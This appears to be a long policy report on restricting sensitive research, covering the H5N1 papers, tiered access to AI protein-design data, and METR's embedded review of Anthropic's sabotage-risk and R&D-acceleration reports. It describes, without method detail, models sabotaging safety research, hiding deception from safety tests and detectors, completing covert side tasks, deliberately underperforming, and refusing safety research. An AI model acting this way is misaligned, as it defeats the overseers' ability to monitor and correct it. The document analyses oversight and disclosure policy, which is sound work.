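Fouchier at first refused to apply for the licence, but he later applied and received it, and *Science* published the paper in June. Without the licence, he might have faced up to six years in prison and $102,000 in fines, according to The Trench, a website about disarmament. Erasmus Medical Center then challenged the licence requirement in court as a matter of principle.

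On 20 September 2013 a court in Haarlem ruled for the government. DutchNews' *Publishing research about disease-carrying virus needs export permit* (2013) reports that the judges thought publishing without a permit would have broken European rules meant to stop the spread of biological weapons. On 15 July 2015 an appeal court annulled the judgment on procedural grounds without deciding whether papers like Fouchier's need a permit, so European scientists still lack a clear answer.

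The uncertainty rarely affects alignment research, since most alignment findings contain nothing on the European control lists. It could affect a Dutch team that tested whether a model would explain how to produce a controlled pathogen and wanted to publish the model's answers. The team could argue that it was doing basic research on how models behave, but officials could reply that the aim was practical if the team had run the test to help a company fix its safeguards.

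### Later US policy

NIH had paid for both studies but did not learn their results until the teams submitted their papers. US policy after 2012 therefore focused on which experiments to fund. Much of it concerned gain-of-function research, a loose term for experiments that give an organism new or stronger abilities, such as spreading more easily.

| Date | Measure | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| March 2012 | Policy on dual-use research of concern | Agencies review research they fund on 15 pathogens and toxins, and may ask authors to redact a paper voluntarily |
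| February 2013 | H5N1 funding framework | The health department reviews proposals to make H5N1 spread between mammals, and expects researchers to share the results broadly |
| October 2014 | Funding pause | The government stops paying for some gain-of-function research on influenza, SARS and MERS |
| January and December 2017 | New framework for enhanced pandemic pathogens | The health department can fund such research again after a higher-level review |
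| May 2024 | Combined policy | One set of rules replaces those of 2012, 2014 and 2017, with effect from May 2025 |
| May 2025 | Executive order | The president suspends federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research |

The NSABB played a smaller role in reviewing individual papers after the dispute. In April 2012 the government removed the power to review specific experiments from the board's charter. Voluntary redaction remained available under the 2012 policy, but by June 2017 no agency had reported using it. Perhaps no paper needed it, or perhaps the H5N1 dispute had made officials reluctant to try it again.

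The 2014 pause followed accidents at government laboratories. Staff had shipped live anthrax bacteria by mistake, found forgotten vials of smallpox virus and contaminated a mild flu strain with H5N1. None of these accidents involved a published paper, and by then the debate had shifted from whether information might help an attacker to whether viruses might escape from a laboratory.

*The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025) traces how the rules on sharing also changed. Under the 2013 framework, researchers were expected to share their results "broadly". The 2017 guidance changed this to communicating them "responsibly", because broad sharing might sometimes make misuse more likely. The 2024 policy kept that wording.

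Epstein counts only four proposals reviewed under the 2017 framework in seven years. The health department approved two with changes, funded only the safer parts of another and turned down the fourth. Yet in a survey of biosafety professionals, 63 of 361 said their institutions did research that might produce such pathogens. Either many respondents misunderstood the definition or the policy was missing most of this research, and Epstein finds neither explanation reassuring. AI companies could have the same problem if they asked each team to decide whether its own project was sensitive enough to need review.

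President Trump signed the executive order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, on 5 May 2025, the day before the 2024 policy was due to take effect. It gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace that policy, and the funding suspension was to last at least until the new policy was ready. The deadline passed in September 2025 without a replacement. The order also called for a strategy to cover research done without federal money, which all the earlier policies had left out. That gap would be much larger in AI, where companies pay for most frontier research themselves, so officials cannot threaten to withdraw a grant.

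### The case for earlier review

By the time an editor sees a dangerous paper, the authors have done the work, told colleagues about it and begun to count on the publication. Editors have almost always published such papers. *Rapid Proliferation of Pandemic Research* lists disputes over the reconstructed 1918 influenza virus, two strains of bird flu and a synthetic horsepox virus, all of which ended in publication. Only a minority of life science journals had a written policy for judging the risks of publishing such work.

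Preprints weaken journal review further. Authors post a preprint online before any journal has reviewed it, so others may already have copied the full paper by the time an editor asks for a redaction. Smith and Sandbrink (2022), in *Open sharing of biotechnology research*, conclude that oversight has to begin earlier in a project. They identify preregistration, in which researchers record their plans before they start, as one opportunity. Scientists introduced preregistration to make results more reliable, but someone could also check the plans for risks.

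This argument is even stronger for AI, where preprints are the norm. A company could review an alignment study before training any models for it. The reviewers would ask what the team expected to find, which details might help a competitor or an attacker, and who would need those details to check the result. Preregistration would also let outside reviewers compare the paper with the plan and see whether the company had left out tests that went badly.

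Early review cannot catch everything. In 2001, researchers working on pest control altered the mousepox virus and unexpectedly made vaccination against it ineffective in mice. Reviewers reading their proposal probably would not have predicted that. Alignment researchers can be similarly surprised. For example, a method for reducing deception might turn out to make training much cheaper. A team therefore needs a second review after it has results but before it shares them with anyone outside.

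Biologists have continued to propose both reforms. *A national framework for managing dual-use research of concern* recommends review before submission for papers with high-consequence methods or data. It also recommends secure platforms that have tiered access and record who has seen what.

Some scientists object that early review slows useful research and discourages people from entering the field. Many universities also refuse grants that let the government review papers before publication, partly to keep the fundamental research exclusion. These concerns apply less to a company that reviews its own plans, since it already decides what its staff may publish.

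### Which parts an alignment paper could withhold

The H5N1 papers divide into the same four parts as an alignment finding.

| Part | In the H5N1 papers | The board's first plan | Who needed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | H5N1 can become able to spread through the air between mammals | Publish | Health officials and the public |
| Evidence | The results in ferrets and the genetic changes that went with them | Publish only in outline | Laboratories that monitor flu strains, and vaccine developers |
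| Method | How the teams made the viruses | Withhold | Scientists who wanted to repeat the work |
| Artefacts | The modified viruses | Not part of the plan; the teams kept them in secure laboratories | A few laboratories doing further research |

The claim was enough to warn governments that a pandemic was possible, but a laboratory checking samples from sick birds also needed to know which genetic changes to look for. An attacker would have wanted the same information, so the board could not remove the dangerous part of the evidence without also removing the part that was supposed to justify the research.

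Readers of a redacted paper could not have checked the claim properly either. They would have known that the ferrets caught the virus, but not enough about the experiment to repeat it or look for mistakes. They would also have found it hard to judge the danger. Even the NSABB, which had the full papers from the start, changed its mind partly because the researchers later clarified how harmful the viruses were. A reader with only the first, redacted versions might have gone on believing Fouchier's description of his virus as one of the most dangerous anyone could make.

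Confidential review worked on a small scale. The 22 participants in Geneva read everything in two days, and the NSABB's foreign experts read the revised papers under licence and returned them. Sharing failed when officials tried to extend it to laboratories worldwide that would need the details for years. An alignment finding may need only three or four reviewers for a month. They can read the full method and publish their opinion of the claim. A company can give them access without first working out how to distribute the details worldwide.

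Distribution becomes a problem again if other developers need the withheld part to protect their own models. Consider a paper about a training change that teaches a model to hide its deception from a popular safety test. Other companies need to know that the test can fail and how to check their own models for the same fault. If the researchers have found a pattern in the model's answers that reveals the deception, they can publish the pattern and keep the training change secret. The H5N1 researchers could not do this, because the mutations that would warn of a dangerous strain were also part of the method for making one.

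Another company may be able to build a reliable detector only by first training a deceptive model of its own, which requires the recipe. In that case, the lab that developed the recipe could train a few small deceptive models and let safety teams test their detectors on them remotely, without sharing the recipe or the weights. This is only a partial substitute, because a detector that works on small models might still fail on a large one.

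The authors should also test whether a redaction would hide anything. Under a confidentiality agreement, they could ask two capable researchers who have not seen the full paper to reconstruct the missing method from the redacted version in two weeks. If the researchers succeed using standard techniques, other laboratories probably can too, and the redaction would hinder honest reviewers more than a determined competitor.

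## A 2025 protein-design paper with restricted data

In October 2025, a team of biosecurity researchers published a paper in *Science* showing that AI tools could redesign dangerous proteins so that the safety checks at DNA suppliers missed many of them. Anyone can read the paper, but a non-profit in Geneva keeps the most sensitive data and code and shares them only with people it has vetted. The researchers arranged this before publishing, whereas in 2012 nobody could find an organisation to hold the H5N1 methods and decide who might read them.

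### What the team found

A scientist who designs a protein on a computer usually orders the DNA that encodes it from a supplier. Suppliers check who the customer is and use software to compare the order with known toxins and pathogens. AI design tools can weaken the software check by producing a protein that may work like a known toxin but has a sequence too different for the software to match.

In autumn 2023, Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Bruce Wittmann, a protein engineer at the company, were preparing a case study for a workshop. They used freely available AI tools to design thousands of new versions of the poison ricin and asked two large DNA suppliers to screen them. Ticong (2025) reported in *'Up to 100%' of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens* that up to 100 per cent passed unnoticed. A White House biosecurity official called this the first "zero day" in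 AI and biology, a computer security term for a flaw that defenders do not yet know about.

The team then worked confidentially with the companies that make and use the screening software. Wittmann recalled on a Microsoft podcast that the major products had a patch for ricin within a week or two. To see whether the patch worked more widely, the team tested about 76,000 redesigned versions of 62 toxins and 10 viral proteins. Before the patch, the software flagged nearly all the original proteins, but some products caught almost none of the redesigned versions that seemed most likely to work. After the patch, the software missed about 3 per cent, according to Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards*.

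The team never made any of these proteins, so nobody knows how many would have been toxic. Later evidence is fairly reassuring. In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) cite a laboratory study of harmless proteins which suggests that the design tools tested may not be good enough to make a protein that both works and gets past the repaired software. They expect this protection to weaken as design tools improve. James Diggans, who runs biosecurity at the supplier Twist Bioscience, told reporters that "close to zero" people have tried to order malicious proteins.

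### Reviewers who disagreed about the danger

The team had to decide whom to tell before the flaw was fixed. According to Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project*, Jacob Beal, who develops screening software at RTX BBN Technologies, argued against excluding anyone who could already repeat the experiment within a few hours. In July 2024, with a fix ready, the team told an industry group of more than 40 DNA companies and other organisations. The team posted a cautious preprint that December.

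Diggans described the review of that first report at a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025). The reviewers' opinions of the danger varied widely and seemed to depend on each person's tolerance for risk. The most cautious reviewers tended to have the most influence, because authors keep removing material until every reviewer is satisfied. Nobody could settle the disagreement by experiment, because that would have meant making and testing possible weapons.

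*Science* rejected the first submission because the description was too vague to reproduce the study, according to The Tech's *Preventing the next bioweapon* (2025), and its reviewers asked for some of the details the team had withheld. Wittmann estimated that the team wrote the original paper within a month and spent another year and a half to nearly two years deciding what to put in it.

Diggans wanted formal norms for deciding what counts as a significant information hazard. RAND, a research organisation, has drafted a structured way to decide when to pause or limit the release of such findings. The question reviewers are asked may also affect how easily they agree. Nick Sofroniew of EvolutionaryScale, which makes AI models of proteins, told the same workshop that his company had asked outside experts to consider concrete, immediate risks, and that they agreed fairly easily. However, they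 may have agreed because the company's model was less contentious.

The protein team eventually asked similar questions about each file, namely what someone could do with it and whether publishing it would change the risk. This let the team restore much of what it had cut from the preprint. A publication committee like the one Navaie proposes could put those questions to anyone who wants a deletion, so that one nervous reviewer could not remove a passage just by being the last to object.

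### How IBBIS controls access

The non-profit is the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS). NTI, a US organisation that works to reduce nuclear and biological threats, launched it in 2024 as an independent body. Tessa Alexanian, its technical lead and one of the paper's authors, explained how the team sorted the withheld material into three tiers.

| Tier | Contents | Help to someone who means harm |
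|---|---|---|
| Lowest | The redesigned protein sequences | Perhaps a little, since the person could make similar ones with free tools |
| Middle | The sequences and a record of which ones the software flagged | Quite a bit more |
| Highest | The complete code for repeating the study | Potentially the most, because somebody has already done the work of assembling it |

Applicants tell IBBIS who they are, where they work and what they want the material for, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews the request. Alexanian said the committee should mostly look for reasons to keep someone out, much as DNA suppliers do with their customers. People at a recognised institution with a plausible purpose should qualify easily. Before receiving anything, approved applicants sign a use agreement that includes non-disclosure terms.

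Horvitz's team gave IBBIS an endowment to store the files and run the scheme permanently. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* compares this endowment to the one for a Stanford study of AI meant to last as long as the university, but does not give the sum. IBBIS can declassify material when the risk subsides, and another trusted organisation would take over if IBBIS had to close. There seems to be no published test for when a risk has subsided and no fixed date for checking. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) points out that two newer proposals for restricting biological data and AI tools call for regular reassessment, which IBBIS could easily adopt.

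Neither Microsoft nor IBBIS appears to have published how many people have requested or received access. So outsiders cannot tell whether the committee admits nearly everyone with a good reason, as Alexanian hoped, or hardly anyone. Wittmann and colleagues also deposited the data from their 2026 paper with IBBIS, so the scheme has at least been used a second time.

### Objections to a non-profit gatekeeper

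IBBIS is unelected, and its technical lead helped write the paper. A scientist who wants to prove the paper wrong has to request the data from an organisation whose employee would be embarrassed if the scientist succeeded. IBBIS could reduce this conflict of interest by keeping authors out of decisions about their own data, but it is unclear whether it does. Horvitz's team also paid for the scheme, but it did so with an endowment, which gives the team less influence than an annual grant it could threaten to stop.

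A government could manage access to the data instead of a non-profit. EBRC (2026), a US consortium for engineering biology, argued for federally run tiered access to biological data, and federal employees already review requests for restricted studies in ImmPort, an immunology database. *Biological data governance in an age of AI*, an article in *Science*, proposes that governments, research funders and other organisations restrict a narrow set of data on pathogens. Officials are more accountable to the public than a non-profit is, but scientists may not trust another country's government to treat them fairly. US agencies also have to answer requests under the Freedom of Information Act, which made it awkward for them to hold the H5N1 methods.

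The developer can also keep control of access, as Biohub does for some restricted uses of its biological AI models. In its *Request for Research Access*, Biohub tells applicants that approval may take up to 30 days. Developer control is simple, but it lets a developer choose its own critics. For a handful of papers a year, an independent non-profit seems better than a government or the developer.

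Unequal access is harder to fix. A committee will recognise a famous university more readily than a small laboratory in a poor country or a researcher working alone. Alexanian said that people without an affiliation can explain why they have none, and Valda Vinson, an editor at *Science*, suggested asking scientists with fewer resources to help design access rules. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) sets out criteria for legitimate users and ways to verify them, so committees would rely less on whether they know the applicant's employer. Authors also have unequal resources, since a doctoral student with an equally dangerous result could not provide an endowment as Microsoft's researchers could. Jaime Yassif of NTI told the National Academies workshop that this is why government funders should help pay for such systems.

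Any scheme that sends out files risks leaks. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) notes that nobody can recall dangerous biological data once it reaches the open web. A non-disclosure agreement only lets IBBIS punish the person responsible, if it can identify them. The main reply is that the team waited until suppliers had repaired their software, and that a capable attacker could rebuild much of the material with free tools anyway. Both points make a leak less worrying, but they also weaken the case for restricting the material at all, particularly the lowest tier. Anthony Gitter of the University of Wisconsin-Madison argued at the workshop that biologists should share openly by default and control access only for very specific needs.

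Critics can also object that a refused applicant has no proper appeal. IBBIS tells rejected applicants its reasons and invites them to reply if they disagree. That is more than many journals offer, but their reply seems to go to the organisation that refused them. An application form for FITBIR, a US government database on brain injuries, names a policy committee that hears appeals. IBBIS could appoint two or three outsiders to hear appeals too.

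The non-disclosure terms should also let applicants who receive the data announce any mistake they find and give their reasons, even if they cannot publish the sequences that prove it. Otherwise, they could repeat the study but couldn't publicly dispute its findings.

### Which alignment materials a non-profit could hold

Horvitz hopes that researchers in other fields will copy the arrangement. Alignment researchers do not seem to have tried it, but it would suit some of their work. Suppose a team finds 500 prompts that lead models to lie without triggering a popular deception detector. The lowest tier could hold the prompts, the middle tier could add a record of which prompts evaded which detectors, and the highest could hold the code that generates new prompts. The team could publish the claim and the counts as soon as the detectors' makers had a fix. It could also agree in advance to release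 the prompts once they no longer evaded any widely used detector.

This works because the danger comes from misuse. A committee can check that an applicant is a real researcher with a sensible plan, and most real researchers have no wish to attack anyone. But if the material is a training recipe, an honest applicant may still work for a competitor. She may want to check the recipe for safety reasons and still be unable to forget it when her employer next trains a model.

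| Material | Who might exploit it | Could a non-profit hold it? |
|---|---|---|
| The exact prompts and scoring rules of a safety test | Developers who want to train a model to pass | Yes |
| Transcripts of attacks on a model's safeguards, and code that produces more | Criminals and spies | Yes, and it could release them after a repair |
| Small models that researchers trained to deceive | Few people | Yes, preferably for remote use |
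| Computing power and pretraining loss for a frontier model | Competitors | Only if competitors cannot apply |
| A frontier model's training recipe | Competitors | Probably not |
| A frontier model's weights | Competitors, criminals and spies | No |

Excluding competitors would protect the recipe but also exclude many of the people best able to find a mistake in it. A non-disclosure agreement would not solve the problem, because a competitor could use the recipe inside its own data centre without showing it to anyone. By contrast, if a user posts a protein sequence online, IBBIS can at least see that somebody has broken the agreement.

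The protein data became less dangerous when DNA suppliers updated their screening, but a training recipe stays valuable until rivals have caught up. A safety review that waits until then may come too late to affect the model.

Microsoft's researchers also had little commercial reason to refuse to deposit their data. They had built their designs with free tools, and Microsoft's business does not depend on selling DNA. An AI company would be sharing a valuable recipe, and it may not want the criticism it would get in return. If the company is American, depositing the recipe in Geneva would also be an export under the US Export Administration Regulations (EAR).

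Some material is sensitive for both safety and commercial reasons. Wittmann and colleagues found in 2026 that some screening products performed better than others, but they identify the makers only by number. Publishing the names would help an attacker choose a supplier with weak software, and could drive away a company's customers. As with an AI company's redactions, a reader cannot tell which concern mattered more. A non-profit could help by letting its committee see the names and record whether safety alone justified withholding them.

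Deliberating for 18 months, as the protein team did, would be a serious problem in alignment, where a model may be obsolete before the discussion ends. Biologists are now trying to respond faster. *Coordinating Vulnerability Disclosure for Biosecurity Sequence Screening Tools* (Alexanian, Beal and Lababidi) describes a consortium that coordinates the response to new flaws in screening software. An alignment non-profit would need similar contacts at every large developer, and would need to draft its tiers and agreements before the first dangerous finding.

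For recipes and frontier weights, the non-profit could in principle run a reviewer's tests itself and return only the scores. But it would need enough computing power to run or even train a frontier model, and security good enough to stop a foreign intelligence service from stealing the model. The company that made the model already has the computers and a strong reason to pay for the security, so it is usually more practical to bring the reviewer to the company.

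## Evaluators inside AI companies

A reviewer who works inside a company can read a training recipe without taking a copy away. Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a nonprofit that tests frontier models, has the most experience with this. In August 2025, a small METR team began by reading one confidential report from Anthropic. By October 2026, Anthropic had given six METR staff members company computers, workspace, and access much like an employee's.

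### The 2025 sabotage report

The confidential report was about sabotage risk, the risk that a model acting on its own contributes significantly to a later catastrophe. A model might do this by spoiling safety research or poisoning its successors' training data, for example. Anthropic concluded that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. Its argument depended partly on alignment findings, such as the claim that Opus 4 was unlikely to have stable, dangerous goals.

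METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) lists what Anthropic shared with METR. METR received both the full draft and the version with planned deletions, so it could compare them. It also read a critique by an internal Anthropic team, sample data from the company's alignment tests, and the evidence Anthropic had used to decide that Opus 4 fell below one of its danger thresholds.

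METR then sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm. One was that nobody had seen the model deliberately do badly in tests. Another was that Anthropic had told METR about any unusual innovation that would substantially change what the model could do. METR published the checklist but could not publish the answers.

To check whether the answers were accurate, METR asked to interview employees who had not seen them. Anthropic invited volunteers and let METR contact them and other staff privately. METR had completed only one interview when it published. That employee's account broadly matched the company's answers, but a single interview is only weak evidence that they were accurate.

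METR's questions led Anthropic to correct a mistake. Anthropic had first answered that training put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning, the text in which it works through a problem. Such pressure matters because a model penalised in training for writing down bad intentions may learn to leave them out. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

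Anthropic gave METR an estimate of how much more "effective compute" it had used for Opus 4 than for an earlier model. Effective compute combines raw computing power with improvements in training methods. METR learned how Anthropic had made the estimate but could not directly verify it.

The public version of the report left out some technical details about how Anthropic filtered its training data and trained its models, how one generation of models differed from the next, and how its internal research was going. Anthropic marked each deletion where it occurred. METR confirmed that the marks were accurate and that the deletions fell under the company's two stated reasons, preventing misuse and protecting commercially sensitive information. It also considered whether each deletion fairly balanced those reasons against the public's interest, and whether it affected any of METR's disagreements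 with the report.

Only two of the deletions mattered to METR's assessment: the effective-compute estimate and some details of how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. METR agreed that Anthropic should remove them but recommended summarising them. The final report disclosed that Anthropic had given METR the estimate, and it included some details about the two models. Readers could not check the estimate, but they knew that METR's opinion depended on it and that METR had not verified it.

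Under its confidentiality agreement with METR, Anthropic reviewed METR's text before publication and made no changes. METR understood informally that Anthropic would check only for leaks and would not try to approve METR's conclusions. This understanding was barely tested, because METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low.

### Five deletions in March 2026

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. This time Anthropic removed five passages from the public version and explained each removal in a footnote. METR had read all five passages, so it could tell readers whether the explanations were accurate.

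| Anthropic's label | Passages | METR's opinion of the label |
|---|---|---|
| Intellectual property protection | 4 | Appropriate, although one passage was commercially sensitive rather than intellectual property |
| Public safety reasons | 1 | Should have been "public safety and operational security reasons" |

METR thought that publishing any of the five passages would have some downside for Anthropic, and that the public would learn little about the risk from it. But it thought Anthropic could release some information from one of them with little downside. The passages had little influence on METR's conclusions.

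Information that had never been in the report had more effect on METR's objections. METR asked more than two dozen questions, and Anthropic's private answers sometimes changed its mind. For example, Anthropic had reported that Opus 4.6 refused to help with AI safety research less often than earlier models. METR objected that nobody had explained why, but dropped the objection after Anthropic explained privately. The public can see that METR accepted the explanation, but can't see the explanation itself.

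A company's private answers could also weaken its own evidence. Anthropic told METR about methodological problems in one of its experiments, which tested whether the model could complete suspicious side tasks without attracting attention. The model was probably worse at this than Anthropic had reported. METR published this admission. It found the lower score slightly reassuring, but now thought other experiments in the report were more likely to contain unnoticed mistakes.

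METR sent Anthropic a draft of its review in February, and Anthropic revised its sabotage report in response. METR then reviewed the revised version and dropped two significant objections and six minor ones. It published both reviews and recommended the earlier one, which assessed the original report (METR, 2026). The later review alone would have given readers a misleadingly good impression of Anthropic's first attempt.

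Before publication, METR also rephrased one minor point that revealed too much about how Anthropic had changed its training between Opus 4.5 and 4.6. METR was free to tell readers about the change, and said that none of its major conclusions depended on the missing information. But Anthropic still had a general right to veto the review. METR accepted this while both sides were experimenting, but wanted future agreements to allow only redactions. Anthropic did not use its veto, though a reviewer who knows that a company can block a report may write it more gently.

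Counting redactions can mislead, because a company can also leave sensitive evidence out of a report entirely. In another review that spring, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's February 2026 report on automated research, in which the company had marked no redactions for METR to comment on. METR noted that the report relied heavily on internal research tests, internal signs of faster progress and a staff survey, which the public saw only in summary. METR did not assess whether Anthropic should have published the rest.

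METR tried the same approach with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI at once in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of risks from the AI agents that companies use internally. METR stated at the start of the report that, except where it noted otherwise, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

### How METR protects what it learns

A company may refuse an evaluator access for fear of leaks, so the evaluator's confidentiality rules affect how much it gets to see. METR (2026) published an outline of its own rules in February.

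METR sorts information into six levels, from public to internally siloed, and starts the name of each document and chat channel with its level. The strictest rules cover unreleased models. Only the researchers evaluating a model may generate or read its answers. They refer to the model by an animal codename such as "playful-panda", even when everyone in the conversation knows which model it is, and call its developer "playful-panda lab".

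New staff practise answering awkward questions in one-to-one training. METR warns them about leaks that an honest person could easily cause:

- A meeting title in a calendar may appear on the screen outside the room.
- An employee who tells a journalist that METR does *not* have access to one model may reveal, by elimination, which model it does have.
- A bet on a public forecasting site may reveal what an employee knows.

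METR also restricts what staff may say about AI companies. They can compare published results or point out that a company's safety policy lacks something METR recommends. Except in official statements, they should avoid broad claims, such as that no company is close to being able to do some task, because listeners may assume the speaker has inside knowledge. This protects companies, but it also means that some of the best-informed outsiders say unusually little in public debate.

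The internal barriers have a similar drawback. If four researchers evaluate a model, a colleague who suspects they misread the results cannot simply open the transcripts to check. In 2025, though, METR eventually got permission to share Anthropic's sabotage report with the rest of its core staff.

METR's computers require hardware-backed logins and approved devices, and outside experts test its security at least once a year, but it has still had two near misses. METR (2026) disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key in March and used it to run up a large bill on public models. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to get internal data through a connection METR had accidentally left exposed. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive, and it has since spent more on security. Working on a company's own computers avoids some of this risk, because the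 most sensitive files never have to be copied to METR's.

### The agreements of autumn 2026

In September 2026, METR was still doing some work on much weaker terms. To assess Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, METR (2026) relied mainly on a questionnaire, one staff interview and scores that Anthropic supplied for 212 benchmarks. It had ten working days to run its own tests. METR drafted a summary, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final wording.

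That month Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to give outside evaluators continuing access like an employee's. Anthropic also signed a White House accord in which AI companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that the METR team had started. According to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026), the team's six members can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessment team.

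A month later, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations: METR; Apollo Research, which tests models for deception; Transluce, which builds tools for examining AI systems; and Goodfire, which studies how models work internally. OpenAI had let independent groups test early versions of its models since GPT-4, but an embedded assessor works more closely with the company than a group that receives a model to test.

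| | METR at Anthropic | The four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Six people with company equipment, workspace and internal tools | Whatever falls within each organisation's agreed scope |
| Payment | None | None for METR; unclear for the other three |
| Veto | Anthropic has none | Assessors publish independently |
| Delay | Unclear | OpenAI may request one |
| Redaction | Anthropic may require narrow redactions | OpenAI may remove confidential information |
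| Right to say that something was removed | METR had it for its November assessment | Unclear |

Anthropic's other evaluators include SecureBio, which works on biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture. They get less access than METR and have more limited rights to publish. Anthropic is also in early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models.

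METR accepts no payment for this work. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* acknowledges that companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given METR access and free tokens, the units in which AI companies measure and sell use of their models. The access is worth more to METR than the tokens, because METR cannot do this research without it and could not buy it elsewhere. Even an unpaid evaluator therefore has a reason to stay on good terms with the company.

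The right to request a delay could matter as much as redaction. Suppose an assessor finishes a critical report two weeks before a model's launch, and OpenAI asks it to wait a month. The assessor may be free to refuse, but it will need OpenAI's cooperation for its next study. If it agrees, millions of people may be using the model by the time the report appears. A contract could reduce this problem by limiting delays to a fixed number of days and letting the assessor announce immediately that it has finished a report.

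Any agreement that lets a company redact an evaluator's report should also let the evaluator say that something was removed. This does the company very little harm and helps readers a great deal. Without this right, an evaluator whose main evidence was redacted has to publish either a conclusion that looks weaker than it is or a report with no sign that anything is missing.

Nationality could also disrupt these teams, since an export order like the one of June 2026 could shut out their foreign members overnight.

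### The assessment of 5 November

In its largest study at Anthropic so far, METR examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. The result matters for safety, though it is not strictly an alignment finding. If AI makes each new model arrive sooner, researchers have less time to find out whether the last one was safe.

METR began the work on 12 August 2026, before the October announcement, and finished on 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff over that period. METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. It took no payment but received free tokens, most of which it used for data analysis.

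*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that the data included staff surveys and the performance of unreleased models. But METR did not have unrestricted access to those models or to Anthropic's internal systems.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The conclusion covers only well-specified tasks, which have clear goals and answers, and METR described its uncertainty as high. METR based the estimate on its team's overall judgement, supported by several calculations.

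| Figure | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
| Growth in Anthropic's capability index since October 2025 | 1.9 times, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 |
| The same calculation under other reasonable choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Estimate that includes other developers' models | 1.4 times |

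The index combines many test scores into one number. Anthropic adapted it from the public Epoch Capabilities Index. The company made as much progress in one year as it would have made in 1.9 years at its old speed.

The confidence interval covers statistical uncertainty under one method of analysis. The range in the third row extends lower because the method itself is open to argument, and a value of 1.1 would leave hardly any acceleration to explain. METR suggested that the estimate in the last row might be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned for benchmarks than other companies' models.

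METR also guessed that AI was responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 per cent. If Anthropic's speed rose from 1 to 2, for example, AI would account for about 0.8 of the increase. METR thought other causes had probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025, but was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain it. It found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

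AP (2026) reported the finding as Anthropic developing its AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier. That summary is fair, but it omits that the finding is limited to well-specified tasks. Many important research tasks, such as choosing which problem to work on, have no clear answer to score, and Lorica notes it is unclear how well the result applies to more complex work.

### What METR could say about the missing evidence

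Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR reports that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated purpose was to withhold confidential details that "could accelerate other AI developers."

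These deletions went much further than those in March, when Anthropic removed five passages that hardly affected METR's opinion. Under the terms announced in October, redactions were to be narrow. The assessment had begun two months before the announcement, so Anthropic and METR may have carried it out under older terms. If the new terms would also have allowed these deletions, "narrow" limits only the kind of information Anthropic may remove, and redactions can still take out much of the argument.

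METR had the right to reveal that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It used a table to separate the important evidence it could discuss from the evidence it could not. It stated that it had described every redaction important to its conclusions, either in the table or at the relevant point in the text. Some descriptions were hard to write because clearly stating what was missing would have revealed the redacted information.

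The table is a useful invention because it shows readers where METR's argument depends on something they cannot check. Critics can then concentrate on those points, and later evaluators know what to ask for. But readers cannot judge how strong a piece of evidence is from its description alone.

An even greater difficulty, which METR acknowledged, was that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it. For example, programmers might report finishing their code three times as fast while experiments take as long as ever because everyone is waiting for computers. One expert might conclude that research has sped up a great deal, and another that it has barely changed. If METR had only copied a number from a secret file, readers would need to trust just its honesty, but because it had to interpret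 the evidence, they also have to trust its judgement.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

In the same study, METR was able to compare the public and private versions of an Anthropic report. In August 2026 the company published a risk report that discussed how much AI was speeding up its research. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the new code in Anthropic's products and systems, and that the company thought AI made its research significantly faster, but less than twice as fast.

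According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the public report described the speed-up as "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97.

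The public wording accurately reflected Anthropic's best guess, which was below two, and the company suspected the true figure was lower still. But a reader would reasonably have pictured something like 1.5 and would not have guessed that Anthropic considered a figure above two plausible. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

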